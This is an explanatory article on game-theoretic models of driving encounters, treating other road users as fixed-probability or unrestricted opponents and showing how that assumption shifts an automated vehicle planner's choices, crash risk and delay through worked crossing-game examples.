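# Other road users as randomised policies in driving games, and how this affects the robustness of planners

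## A driving encounter as a game

In research on automated driving, a driving game is a mathematical model of an encounter between road users in which the result for each depends on what the others do. The model comes from game theory, the mathematics of interdependent decisions. Engineers use it to design the planner, the software that chooses an automated vehicle's manoeuvre or trajectory. By convention, the vehicle whose planner is under study is called the ego vehicle and the other road user is called the opponent, a term that does not imply hostility. The planner's design requires an assumption about how the opponent will act, and human drivers are hard to predict. One of the simplest assumptions is that the opponent follows a randomised policy, a rule under which it picks each action with a certain probability. A planner is robust if it still drives safely and makes progress when the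 real opponent does not match the assumption.

When two cars reach a crossing without traffic signals at the same moment, each driver does best to go if the other waits and to wait if the other goes, so neither can choose a move without some guess about the other. Priority rules decide many such meetings, but drivers do not always know or follow them. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, describe these crossings as negotiations, in which a driver reads the other car's creeping or hesitation as a sign of who will go first. A car that cannot negotiate may wait a long time. Autoblog (2015) reports that in 2009 a Google test car sat at a four-way stop waiting for the other cars to go, while their drivers kept inching forward.

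### Players, actions and payoffs

The players in a game are its decision-makers, here the two cars. Each has a set of actions, such as going or waiting, and a payoff function, which assigns a number to every combination of actions, with higher numbers for results that are better for that player. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) lists the assumptions of the standard theory. The players choose simultaneously, each wants the largest payoff it can get, and all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Choices count as simultaneous if neither player sees the other's choice before making its own. The other assumptions are harder to accept on a road, where drivers can be inconsistent or not thinking about the other car.

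Payoffs also need a common unit, since a planner has to weigh a few seconds of delay against a small chance of a crash. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, used time. They had 27 volunteers on foot meet a small automated vehicle whose controller treated a collision as equal to 100 seconds of delay. They note that people in real traffic would presumably put the figure in the millions of seconds.

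The example below, the crossing game, uses plain points. The ego vehicle can Go, Slow or Stop, and the opponent can Go or Yield. The ego vehicle's payoffs are these:

| Ego vehicle's action | Opponent yields | Opponent goes |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −100 |
| Slow | 8 | −10 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

If both cars go, they are certain to crash, which has a payoff of −100. Slow means rolling cautiously into the crossing. If the opponent yields, Slow gains almost as much as Go. If the opponent goes, Slow has an expected payoff of −10, because hard braking subtracts 5 and a 5% chance of a crash subtracts another 5 on average (0.05 × 100). Stop has a payoff of 0 whatever the opponent does. The numbers are invented, and they make the risks far larger than on a real road so that simple arithmetic shows their effects.

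A player that settles on one action follows a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the actions. For example, an opponent might go in one encounter out of five and yield in the other four. Against such an opponent, each action has an expected payoff, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. LaValle, in *Randomized Strategies*, describes this as the payoff that emerges when the same game is played repeatedly. In any single encounter, the ego vehicle still gets one of the results in the table, and a low probability does not make the −100 result less severe.

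### Best responses and cautious ones

A best response is the action with the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. If *u*(*a*, *b*) is the ego vehicle's payoff when it plays *a* and the opponent plays *b*, then *a* is a best response to *b* when *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ *u*(*a*′, *b*) for every other available action *a*′. Go is the best response to an opponent that is sure to yield, since its payoff of 10 is higher than the alternatives' 8 and 0. Stop is the best response to one that is sure to go. Slow is not the best response in either case, so it is worth considering only when the planner is unsure what the opponent will do.

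A planner could also choose the action with the least bad worst case, without predicting what the other driver will do. The worst results are −100 for Go, −10 for Slow and 0 for Stop, so it would choose Stop. Game theorists call an action chosen in this way a security strategy. The lecture notes *Regret Minimization and Security Strategies* motivate it with an opponent that can foresee the player's choice and wants to do as much damage as possible. This assumption fits a driver poorly, because the driver would be in the same crash.

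The notes apply the security strategy to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses face. With the notes' payoffs it works well: both drivers swerve and each gets 100, one point less than a driver gets for driving on while the other swerves. The strategy works less well at the crossing, because waiting, unlike swerving, doesn't get the cars past each other. If the opponent has matching payoffs and reasons in the same way, both cars wait and get 0, when one of them could have had 10.

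Manufacturers nevertheless generally program automated vehicles to stop when they are unsure, Fortune (2025) noted in its report on a power cut that darkened traffic signals across San Francisco and left robotaxis stalled. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But the cars also sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. These delays came from a queue of requests rather than another road user's strategy, but they still show that the zero for Stop in the table is too favourable. Soni and Fox describe a further problem that grows with time, because pedestrians learn that they can step in front of a vehicle that always yields, and it may then hardly move at all.

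### Two equilibria and no referee

So far only the ego vehicle's payoffs have mattered. Suppose now that each car has just two actions, going or waiting (Stop for the ego vehicle, Yield for the opponent), and that both have the same payoffs. Each cell gives the ego vehicle's payoff first:

| | Opponent yields | Opponent goes |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle goes | 10, 0 | −100, −100 |
| Ego vehicle stops | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |

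A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only its own. Checking the cells one by one finds two. When the ego vehicle goes and the opponent yields, the ego vehicle would drop from 10 to 0 by stopping, and the opponent would drop from 0 to −100 by going, so neither has a reason to change. The mirror image, in which the opponent goes and the ego vehicle stops, is stable for the same reason. The other two cells are not. If both wait, either could gain 10 by going, and if both go, either could save itself 100 by waiting. (There is also an equilibrium in which both cars choose at random; it depends on the drivers' incentives in a way that needs its own treatment.)

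So the theory rules out the crash and the standoff as stable outcomes but doesn't determine who goes first. The payoffs add up to 10 in both equilibria, so efficiency doesn't favour either one. The cars collide if each acts on the equilibrium it prefers, and neither moves if each acts on the one the other prefers. In *How Bad is Selfish Driving*, Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022) regard this coordination problem as arguably the hard part of driving interactions. A planner therefore needs more than a list of the equilibria. It also needs a belief about which one this particular opponent will act on.

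### What sets driving games apart

Zanardi and colleagues treat driving games as a special class because of the way their costs divide. Joint costs depend on what all the players do: a collision, or coming too close. Personal costs depend only on a player's own trajectory, such as discomfort from harsh acceleration or slow progress towards its destination. Writing *γ* for everyone's trajectories together and *γᵢ* for those of player *i* alone, the cost to player *i* is

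*Jᵢ*(*γ*) = *Jᵢ*ᵖʳᵒˣ(*γ*) + *Jᵢ*ᵖᵉʳ(*γᵢ*),

where the first term rises as the cars get closer and the second covers comfort and progress. Avoiding collisions normally takes priority over everything else. Since a crash is bad for both cars, their interests are only partly opposed, unlike those of two chess players.

The payoffs in the two-action crossing game divide in the same way, into a personal part and a joint part. A car that goes gains 10 whatever the other does, which is the personal part. The joint part is a loss of 110 for each car if both go, which leaves each with −100.

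Liu and Liu (2026), in *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations*, split each car's cost into a part that depends on its own plan and a sum of pairwise parts, each the same for both cars in the pair. A game with such costs is a potential game, meaning that when one player alone changes its plan, a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as that player's cost. Finding an equilibrium then becomes an ordinary problem of minimising the potential, and an equilibrium in pure strategies always exists, which is not true of games in general.

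When the game uses payoffs instead of costs, the planner looks for the maximum of the potential. In the crossing game, the potential is the sum of the personal gains minus the joint loss, counted once. It is 10 when exactly one car goes, 0 when both wait and −90 when both go (10 + 10 − 110). The two equilibria are the outcomes where exactly one car goes, and because they have the same potential, maximising it does not select between them. The symmetry condition is also hard to meet in real traffic, since a lorry and a bicycle, for example, do not have the same stake in avoiding each other.

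Real encounters often involve more than two road users and more than three actions. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) gives a reason for modelling only two players. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic mostly watches the first gap and the nearest approaching car, and the cars behind largely follow that one, so a crowded scene can often be split into a series of two-player games. Go, Slow and Stop simplify a continuous range of actions, which are accelerations in that model and whole trajectories in others.

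### Predicting first, or predicting and planning together

Most automated vehicles plan around forecasts of other road users rather than starting by solving a game. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual modular system, in which the software detects the surrounding road users (perception), forecasts where each will be over the next few seconds (prediction), searches for a trajectory that fits around the forecasts (planning), and turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and braking (control). The forecast is made before the plan and so cannot depend on it. In effect, the planner assumes that nobody will react to what the ego vehicle does.

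Ignoring how other drivers respond to the ego vehicle's plan hardly matters in light traffic, but in a dense merge it can stop the car altogether. If the forecast has every car in the next lane keeping its speed and distance, no gap is long enough, and the ego vehicle waits at the end of its lane, even though a driver might well have made room if it had begun to edge across. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that a more accurate forecast of the same kind would not solve it, because the forecast still would not depend on the plan.

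Interaction-aware planning adds that link by predicting how the opponent would probably respond to each action the ego vehicle might take. In the crossing game, a predict-then-plan system uses the same probabilities for Go and Yield in every row of the table, while an interaction-aware planner may use different ones for each row.

The planner needs a forecast of what other drivers will do, but that forecast now depends on the planner's own choice. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, address this by sampling many candidate trajectories for the ego vehicle. A learned model generates several possible responses to each, and the planner weighs the candidates by their average cost. These queries take computing time, which Distelzweig and colleagues reduce by assuming that other drivers respond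 to a car's apparent intention rather than its exact path, so one forecast can serve many similar plans. Another option is to optimise everybody's trajectories together, but that treats all the cars as if they shared one objective.

In simulated merges into an adjacent lane, Mustafa and colleagues' planner completed 75% of attempts and a predict-then-plan planner 37.5%. In their on-ramp tests, with 20 runs per planner, the new planner had no collisions and the predict-then-plan planner had two. Three simpler planners that, like the new one, took the opponent's reactions into account had three, four and five. These collisions are too few to rank the last four planners. Still, it is plausible that, as the paper suggests, the simpler planners collided because they wrongly predicted that the other car would make way. A planner that models its influence on other drivers may overestimate that influence.

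Evidence also suggests that better forecasts help current planners less than one would expect. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals* (2025) reports that existing integrated planners planned no better when given the true responses of other road users. In one scene, a planner avoided a pedestrian when it used its own learned forecast but collided when given the correct one. Common benchmarks may hide part of the benefit because they contain few strongly interactive scenes, which are where Distelzweig and colleagues report their largest gains. The case for planning and predicting together rests on merges, narrow gaps and contested crossings rather than everyday lane-keeping.

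### Deciding again and again

Each car in the crossing game makes only one choice, whereas a real planner makes a new one several times a second. Liu and Liu simulated five cars at a crossing and had the planner solve the game every 0.24 seconds, looking 2.4 seconds ahead each time. The planner carried out only the first step of each plan, without committing to the rest, and then planned again from the cars' new positions. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning. The vehicle in Soni and Fox's experiment chose between full and half speed every half second.

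Replanning lets a planner correct its mistakes. A forecast of what a driver will do in two seconds is unreliable, but after a quarter of a second the planner can detect whether the other car has begun to brake. The previous plan, shifted forward by one step, is a good first guess for the new one, because the situation has usually changed little. Liu and Liu found that this shortcut worked well while the cars were far apart, but its errors grew near the middle of the crossing, where the cars affected one another most and the game changed quickly between steps.

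At their rate, a crossing that lasts six seconds contains 25 decisions. An early Go is therefore less final than it appears in the table, since the ego vehicle can still brake if the opponent keeps coming, as long as it has enough distance left to stop. Slow also has a value that the table leaves out, because it lets the ego vehicle observe the opponent again before it is too late to stop.

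## What it means to give another driver fixed action probabilities

A fixed-probability opponent chooses each action with a set probability, whatever the ego vehicle does. If *q*(*b*) is the probability of the opponent's action *b*, then it stays *q*(*b*) for every action *a* that the ego vehicle might take. In the crossing game, one number describes such an opponent completely. If it yields with probability 0.9, it goes with probability 0.1. The ego vehicle's expected payoff from an action is then

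*U*(*a*) = 0.9 × *u*(*a*, Yield) + 0.1 × *u*(*a*, Go).

This comes to −1 for Go (9 − 10), 6.2 for Slow (7.2 − 1) and 0 for Stop, so Slow is the best response.

The calculation does not use the other driver's payoffs. The modeller sets the action probabilities, perhaps from traffic data or perhaps by guesswork. A mixed strategy in a Nash equilibrium also assigns probabilities to actions, but those probabilities have to fit the players' incentives.

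### From a game to a decision problem

A planner that decides several times a second has to extend this calculation over time, usually with a Markov decision process (MDP), which models a single agent acting repeatedly in an uncertain environment. An MDP has a set of states (here, the positions and speeds of both cars), a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

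Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, sets out how a game turns into an MDP once the other players' policies are fixed. Let *π*(*b* | *s*) be the probability that the opponent takes action *b* in state *s*, and let *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*) be the probability that the two cars' actions together lead to state *s*′. The ego vehicle then faces the transition probabilities

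*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ *π*(*b* | *s*) · *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*),

where the sum runs over the opponent's actions. Averaging the rewards in the same way completes the MDP. The opponent has become part of the environment, like a patch of ice on which the car slides one time in ten, and the optimal policy of the MDP is exactly a best response to it.

The derivation also covers opponents whose action probabilities vary with the state, as long as *π* is stationary, meaning that the same state always gives the same probabilities. Pedestrians who gradually learn that a vehicle always gives way break this condition.

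Suppose, for example, that both cars stand at the crossing, that the opponent chooses again each second with the same probabilities, and that the ego vehicle loses 1 point for each second it waits. If the opponent goes while the ego vehicle waits, the road is clear and the ego vehicle then receives its 10 points. Let *V* be the value of standing at the line. Go and Slow are still worth −1 and 6.2. Waiting is worth −1 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.9*V* = 0.9*V*, where the 0.9*V* term covers the nine times out of ten that nothing has changed a second later. *V* is the largest of the three values, so it equals 6.2, and the ego vehicle should roll in slowly at once. If it lost only 0.2 points per second, it would do better to let the opponent go first, which takes ten seconds on average and leaves 10 − 2 = 8 points.

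The planner saves computation because it never has to work out what the opponent expects the ego vehicle to do. A best response to a stationary opponent always exists, as *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) notes, and the planner does not have to choose between equilibria. Software can solve the MDP by starting with rough values for the states and repeatedly replacing each one with the value of the best action there. These updates are guaranteed to converge when future rewards are discounted. Garrido-Merchán explains why the same procedure can fail when every update has to find a Nash equilibrium. The players would have to agree on which equilibrium to use at each state, and even then the values are not guaranteed to converge.

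An opponent with fixed action probabilities does not react to the ego vehicle, so the model can overstate or understate the danger. When the ego vehicle is already halfway across, nearly every real driver on the other road will brake, but an opponent with a fixed 10% probability of going will still go one time in ten. If the ego vehicle hesitates, a real driver who was about to yield may take the gap, and the model leaves this out. Letting the probabilities depend on the state, or on the ego vehicle's planned move, corrects some of these errors, but the probabilities are then no longer fixed.

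### Four readings of "yields with probability 0.9"

Read literally, fixed action probabilities describe a driver who chooses at random. Few people deliberately do this at a crossing, but a driver whose decision depends on a passing mood or a chance glance looks much the same to an observer.

Fixed action probabilities may also describe a population in which nine drivers in ten always yield and the tenth always goes. The only randomness is in which driver the planner encounters. In lecture slides on mixed equilibria, Battigalli (2026) interprets mixed strategies this way, as statistical distributions of actions across populations.

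The probability can also reflect the planner's own ignorance. Suppose a worn sign determines who has priority at a crossing, and every driver there obeys it. The planner cannot read the sign but is 90% confident that it favours the ego vehicle. It therefore assigns a probability of 0.9 to the opponent yielding, even though the sign already determines what the opponent will do.

Finally, a driver may intend to yield but fail one time in ten, for example by overlooking a car behind a windscreen pillar. Game theorists use such random slips to model players who know what is best for them but do not always do it.

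Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from variation that no further data would remove, and epistemic if it comes from limited data or a wrong model. *When Context Is Not Enough* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to drivers who follow another car. Deliberate randomness and slips are aleatoric, and ignorance about the sign is epistemic. A mixed population of drivers is harder to classify, because the planner can never learn from general traffic data which kind of driver is approaching, but might find out by watching that driver for a few seconds.

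In a single encounter with a single decision, the four readings give the same expected payoffs and call for the same action, Slow. They can call for different actions once the planner has observed something. Suppose that the opponent in the first encounter went, and that the ego vehicle then meets another car at the same crossing. Its best action is as follows:

| Reading of 0.9 | The same driver returns | A different driver arrives |
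|---|---|---|
| The driver randomises | Slow | Slow |
| 90% of drivers always yield | Stop | Slow |
| The planner is 90% sure of the priority rule | Stop | Stop |
| The driver slips 10% of the time | Slow | Slow |

If drivers randomise or slip independently each time, the first encounter doesn't help predict the next. In the mixed population, seeing a driver go shows that this driver always goes, but the next stranger still yields with probability 0.9. If the probability reflected uncertainty about the sign, seeing one car go is enough to show that everybody on the other road has priority.

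The readings also differ in how the risk is spread. Suppose 1,000 ego vehicles all choose Slow, each at a crossing with the same kind of worn sign, and Slow has a 5% chance of a crash when the opponent goes. If the opponents are a random sample of a mixed population, about 100 go and about five vehicles crash. If the uncertainty is about what the sign means, there is a 90% chance of no crashes and a 10% chance of about 50. The average is five in both cases, but an operator is unlikely to treat them as the same risk.

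Slips and deliberate randomness call for different actions when the ego vehicle can influence what causes them. Suppose that sounding the horn corrects nine slips in ten. The probability that the opponent goes then falls to 0.01, which raises the expected payoff of Go to 8.9 and that of Slow to 7.82, so Go becomes the best action. The horn would not change the behaviour of a driver who had noticed the ego vehicle and decided to go anyway.

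Real drivers vary in more than one of these ways at once. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, used recordings of 11 people who each followed an automated car up to 12 times through the same programme of speeds. Lasting differences between drivers accounted for 75.3% of the variance that remained after the analysis, and variation between runs by the same driver accounted for 24.7%. The split may be different for yielding, but these car-following results suggest that a good part of the apparent randomness in pooled traffic data comes from mixing different drivers.

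### One draw per encounter or a new draw at each step

When an encounter lasts several seconds, the modeller also has to decide how often the opponent draws its action. If a driver decides once, with a 10% chance of going, then the chance that the driver goes at some point in the encounter is 10%. If the model redraws the decision every second for ten seconds, the driver has to yield ten times running, and the chance of going at least once is

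1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

The chance that the driver goes at some point then depends on the length of the planner's time step. Over the 25 decisions of the six-second crossing described earlier, a 10% chance at each step gives about a 93% chance of going at least once. To keep the total at 10% over ten one-second draws, the modeller would have to lower the chance per draw to about 1%. A probability of going therefore means little unless the modeller states the period it covers.

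Redrawing can also make a model too optimistic. Suppose that a driver's acceleration differs from the forecast by +1 or −1 m/s², with equal probability, over 3 seconds. If the driver draws once and keeps to it, the car ends up ½ × 1 × 3² = 4.5 m ahead of the forecast or 4.5 m behind it. If the driver redraws every 0.1 seconds, the 30 draws largely cancel out. A deviation drawn at step *k* shifts the final position by its size times 0.1² × (30 − *k* + ½), because an early change in speed has longer to act. Since the draws are independent, their variances add:

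0.1⁴ × (0.5² + 1.5² + … + 29.5²) ≈ 0.90 m²,

which gives a standard deviation of about 0.95 m. With a safety margin of 3 m, half of the drivers who draw once would use up the whole margin by arriving early, compared with fewer than one in a thousand of those who redraw. Shorter steps make the difference larger, because the spread shrinks with the square root of the step length. At 0.05 seconds it is only 0.67 m.

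The two calculations give opposite results because the dangers differ in how many draws they require. Going once is enough to cause a crash, so each extra draw adds another chance of one. Arriving several metres early requires many deviations in the same direction, which independent draws rarely produce.

Measurements of real drivers support something between a single lasting draw and a fresh draw at each step. Zhou and colleagues removed the predictable part of each driver's acceleration and found that the remainder had a correlation of 0.569 with itself 5 seconds later. The correlation was 0.219 in a simulation with independent noise and 0.641 in one with persistent disturbances. They also fitted the independent-noise model to the drivers and computed bands that should have contained 90% of the distances in held-out runs, but contained only 42.1%. Errors in the model's predictable part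 contributed to this shortfall, so the independence assumption does not explain all of it.

Some of this persistence probably comes from things that trajectory data do not record. Zhang and colleagues mention memory, errors of perception, brake lights, the weather and the driver's state of mind. Their model lets deviations persist longer in some traffic situations than in others. On recordings from German motorways, it produced lower simulation errors than models without random deviations and models in which persistence was constant.

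If the opponent picks a whole policy at the start and keeps it, planning takes more computation because the ego vehicle cannot see which policy was picked. As *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) points out, the problem is then formally a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden. The opponent's past actions are evidence of its policy, so the planner has to remember them or keep a running estimate of the policy. If the opponent redraws independently at every step, its past actions provide no such evidence, and an ordinary MDP is enough.

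### How recent planners describe the opponent

Several recent planners combine a lasting draw with repeated ones. Qi, Aori and colleagues (2025), in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving*, compare planners for a car that merges from a ramp. All of them use model predictive control (MPC), an optimising form of receding-horizon planning. In the underlying driver model, the opponent's acceleration at each step is a random draw from a normal (Gaussian) distribution:

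*uₜ* ~ 𝒩(*μ*, *σ*²).

The mean *μ* follows a reaction rule. Far from the ego vehicle, the opponent steers its speed towards its preferred cruising speed. Within a set distance, the rule becomes

*μ* = *K*(*v*ᵉᵍᵒ + *θ*Δ*v* − *v*ᵒᵖᵖ),

where *K* sets how sharply the driver responds, *v*ᵉᵍᵒ and *v*ᵒᵖᵖ are the two cars' speeds, Δ*v* is a fixed difference in speed, and *θ* is a hidden parameter. A cautious driver has *θ* = −1 and aims to travel slower than the ego vehicle, which opens a gap. An aggressive driver has *θ* = +1 and aims to travel faster, which closes it. If the ego vehicle is doing 8 m/s and Δ*v* is 2 m/s, the cautious driver aims for 6 m/s and the aggressive one for 10.

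In terms of the four readings, *θ* represents a population with two kinds of driver, and the noise represents slips or whims. The noise is independent from step to step, so it averages out, as in the calculation above. Qi and colleagues' planners look ahead 15 steps of 0.05 seconds each. Over that time, independent noise of 1 m/s² would shift the opponent by about 8 cm, while a lasting deviation of the same size would shift it by 28 cm. The reaction rule shrinks the effect of the noise further by pulling the opponent's speed back to its target. Almost all of the lasting variation therefore comes from *θ*, and because *θ* has only two values, the model cannot represent a driver who yields but more reluctantly than most.

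The planners represent the future as a scenario tree, which branches wherever the opponent might act in different ways. One of them, the reactive branch planner, redraws *θ* at every node. Its tree branches at each of the first two steps, so in two of its four branches the driver's type changes within a tenth of a second. Each simulated driver, however, keeps the same *θ* for the whole run. More elaborate planners in the comparison learn the driver's type by estimating *θ* from the opponent's behaviour.

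The results also suggest that the reaction rule helps the planner merge ahead of the other car. In a simpler tree, the opponent keeps its current acceleration apart from independent noise, so its probabilities do not depend on the ego vehicle's plan, much like those of a fixed-probability opponent. Over 600 simulated merges, the planner with this tree merged ahead in 4.6% of runs, compared with 24.6% for the reactive branch planner. Neither had a collision. The reactive planner's average computing time was 0.43 seconds, compared with 0.32 for the simpler one. But the simulated drivers followed the same reaction rule that the reactive planner assumed, which gave it an advantage it might not have on a real ramp.

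*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to several lanes and up to five opponents at a time. Each opponent has its own *θ*, and the noise is independent across cars and time steps. Once the ego vehicle has moved into the lane ahead of an opponent, a second part of the reaction rule applies. The opponent then adjusts its speed to keep a normal following distance, whether it is cautious or aggressive, so even an aggressive driver stops contesting the gap. The model ignores the opponents' reactions to one another.

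Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so a tree built from random samples may contain reactions that the ego vehicle cannot avoid. Zhu and colleagues therefore allow the planner to violate its safety distance for a large penalty, because a strict rule could leave it with no plan. Computing time is also a problem. Solving the full problem on a three-lane motorway took about 0.4 to 3 seconds. A neural network that fixes most of the yes-or-no decisions in advance reduced this to 0.3 to 0.65 seconds in most cases, which is still longer than the planner's 0.2-second step.

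### Probabilistic and unrestricted drivers in formal verification

Simulations can only sample the ways an encounter might unfold. In probabilistic model checking, a program instead calculates whether a mathematical model of a system meets a precisely stated requirement. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) surveys the method and two programs that carry it out, PRISM and PRISM-games.

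A modeller can treat another driver as probabilistic or as unrestricted. A probabilistic driver's action probabilities become part of the transition probabilities, and the model is an MDP. The program can then calculate, for example, the highest probability with which the ego vehicle can reach the far side without a crash. For an unrestricted driver, the model lists the possible actions without giving them probabilities. The model is then a game, and the program searches for a strategy that meets the requirement whatever strategy the driver follows. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of software that can stop a vehicle safely with probability at least 0.99, "regardless of the actions of other road users".

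In the crossing game, whether a manoeuvre passes can depend on whether the other driver has fixed action probabilities or is unrestricted. Suppose the crash probability must be at most 1%. Against a driver who goes with probability 0.1, Slow has a crash probability of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% and passes. Against an unrestricted driver, the program has to allow for the case in which the driver goes, where the crash probability is 5%, so Slow fails and only Stop passes.

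A guarantee based on fixed action probabilities is only as reliable as those probabilities. A guarantee against an unrestricted driver doesn't need them, but it still depends on which actions the model includes. If the model offers the driver only Go and Yield, the guarantee does not cover a driver who swerves or reverses. Planning for an unrestricted driver also tends to make vehicles very cautious. In Qi and colleagues' comparison, one planner prepared for the worst acceleration the opponent could choose at each step. It kept the largest distance of all the planners tested, but it merged ahead of the other car in only 1% of runs and had the longest average completion time, at 5.85 seconds.

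The modeller can also choose an option between these extremes. One way to allow for probabilities that may be somewhat wrong is to give a range for each and require the guarantee to hold throughout the range. The modeller can also give the driver its own goal and use PRISM-games to look for a Nash equilibrium.

The choice of driver model also affects the amount of computation. For simple requirements, such as reaching a goal while avoiding a hazard, an MDP can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states, according to the 2022 survey. If both cars choose at the same moment and the other driver is unrestricted, the program has to solve a small optimisation problem for every state in every round. If the other driver has a separate goal, the program has to find all the equilibria of a small game each time. The problem can be harder still if the driver's type is hidden, because the model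 becomes a POMDP. For requirements with no time limit, the general problem is then undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, and the available programs calculate upper and lower bounds instead.

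## How the assumed probability changes the planner's choice and its crash risk

Against a fixed-probability opponent that goes with probability *p*, the ego vehicle's expected payoffs in the crossing game are

*U*(Go) = 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*

*U*(Slow) = 8(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 8 − 18*p*

*U*(Stop) = 0.

The best response is Go while *p* is below 2/92 (about 2.2%), Slow from there up to 8/18 (about 44.4%), and Stop beyond that. Go scores 2 points more than Slow if the opponent yields and 90 fewer if the opponent goes, so Go is worth choosing only if the opponent is at least 45 times as likely to yield as to go. Slow scores 8 points more than Stop if the opponent yields and 10 fewer if the opponent goes, so it beats Stop once the opponent is more than 1.25 times as likely to yield as to go.

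The table gives the expected payoffs for three values of *p*, with the probability of a crash in brackets:

| Probability that the opponent goes | Go | Slow | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 (2%) | 7.64 (0.1%) | 0 (0%) |
| 10% | −1 (10%) | 6.2 (0.5%) | 0 (0%) |
| 50% | −45 (50%) | −1 (2.5%) | 0 (0%) |

### Crash risk rises and drops in steps

The probability of a crash is *p* under Go, 0.05*p* under Slow and zero under Stop. If the planner knows *p* and plays its best response, the crash probability rises with *p* to 2.2%, drops to 0.11% when the planner switches from Go to Slow, rises again to 2.2%, and drops to zero when it switches to Stop.

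The expected payoff has no such jumps. At the first switching point, Go and Slow both have an expected payoff of 7.6 points, even though Go is 20 times as likely to end in a crash. Near that point, a tiny change in the estimate of *p* hardly affects the average payoff but greatly changes the number of crashes.

A less predictable opponent can therefore lead to fewer crashes. If the opponent goes 2% of the time, a forecast that it will yield is right 98% of the time, but the ego vehicle chooses Go and crashes in 2% of encounters. If the opponent goes half the time, it is as hard to predict as possible, but the ego vehicle stops, so it loses time and never crashes.

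This holds only for a planner that takes the probabilities into account. A planner that prepared only for the opponent's most likely action would choose Go whenever *p* was below 50%. Against an opponent that goes 40% of the time, it would crash in 40% of encounters and average −34 points.

Some planners start from the most likely behaviour and add a safeguard. The planner in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether another car will turn left, turn right or keep straight, and plans around the most likely one. When two manoeuvres are about equally likely, the planner's estimate of the other car's position becomes less certain. This raises the calculated collision probability, which makes the ego vehicle more likely to yield.

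### Overconfidence and overcaution

Suppose the planner assumes that the opponent goes 2% of the time, but the true figure is 10%. The planner chooses Go, crashes in 10% of encounters and averages −1 point. If it had assumed 10%, it would have chosen Slow, crashed in 0.5% of encounters and averaged 6.2 points.

Now suppose the planner assumes 50% when the true figure is 2%. It stops every time, never crashes and averages 0 points. If it had assumed 2%, it would have chosen Go and averaged 7.8.

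The planner loses about as many points per encounter from overconfidence (7.2) as from overcaution (7.8). Over 1,000 encounters, however, the overconfident planner has about 100 crashes instead of five, while the overcautious one has none instead of about 20, so overcaution looks like an improvement if only crashes are counted.

Crashes are recorded, but an operator can measure the time lost to overcaution only by estimating how long the crossing should have taken. In principle, the operator could also count how often other drivers yield. But real drivers may go because the ego vehicle has stopped, and the count would then seem to confirm that the planner was right to expect them to go.

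A wrong assumed probability doesn't always lead to a worse choice. If the planner assumes 5% and the true figure is 40%, it chooses Slow, which is the best action at both probabilities, although its average payoff is 0.8 instead of the 7.1 it calculated.

Justifying Go over Slow also takes much more evidence than justifying Slow over Stop. If every driver seen at a crossing has yielded, six drivers are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that *p* is below 44.4%, where the planner switches from Stop to Slow. It takes 137 such drivers to conclude that *p* is below 2.2%, where the planner switches from Slow to Go.

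Simulations show the same trade-off between crashes and delay. In *When to Probe and When to Act*, Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026) tested four versions of a planner in merges and at crossings without signals, in 2,880 runs that varied the other driver's aggressiveness and the quality of the sensors. A version that treated its best estimate of the situation as certain collided in 5.6% of runs and took 5.01 seconds on average. A version with a fixed safety margin collided in 0.5% but took 7.92 seconds. The full planner, which widens its margin when it is unsure about the other driver and narrows it again later, collided in 0.9% and took 5.63 seconds. The fixed-margin version had the fewest collisions, but it completed 86.7% of its runs successfully, compared with 92.9% for the full planner.

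In 100 simulated encounters at a four-way crossing, Xu and colleagues replaced their planner's estimate of the other car's manoeuvre with a random guess, held with complete certainty and wrong two times in three. Collisions rose from none to 29, all of them when the other car kept straight or turned left. A wrong guess did no harm when the other car turned right, because its path then did not cross the ego vehicle's. The average travel time hardly changed (11.9 seconds with the proper estimate and 11.3 with the guess), but it covered only the trials in which the ego vehicle arrived safely.

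### Other ways to weigh a rare crash

Maximising the expected payoff is only one way to weigh a small chance of a crash. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) compares rules that turn a range of possible costs into a single number, where a cost is a payoff with its sign reversed. The expected cost treats a 1% chance of losing 100 points as equal to a certain loss of 1 point. Minimising the worst-case cost leads to the security strategy. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car would never leave the garage if it followed this strategy to rule out every crash.

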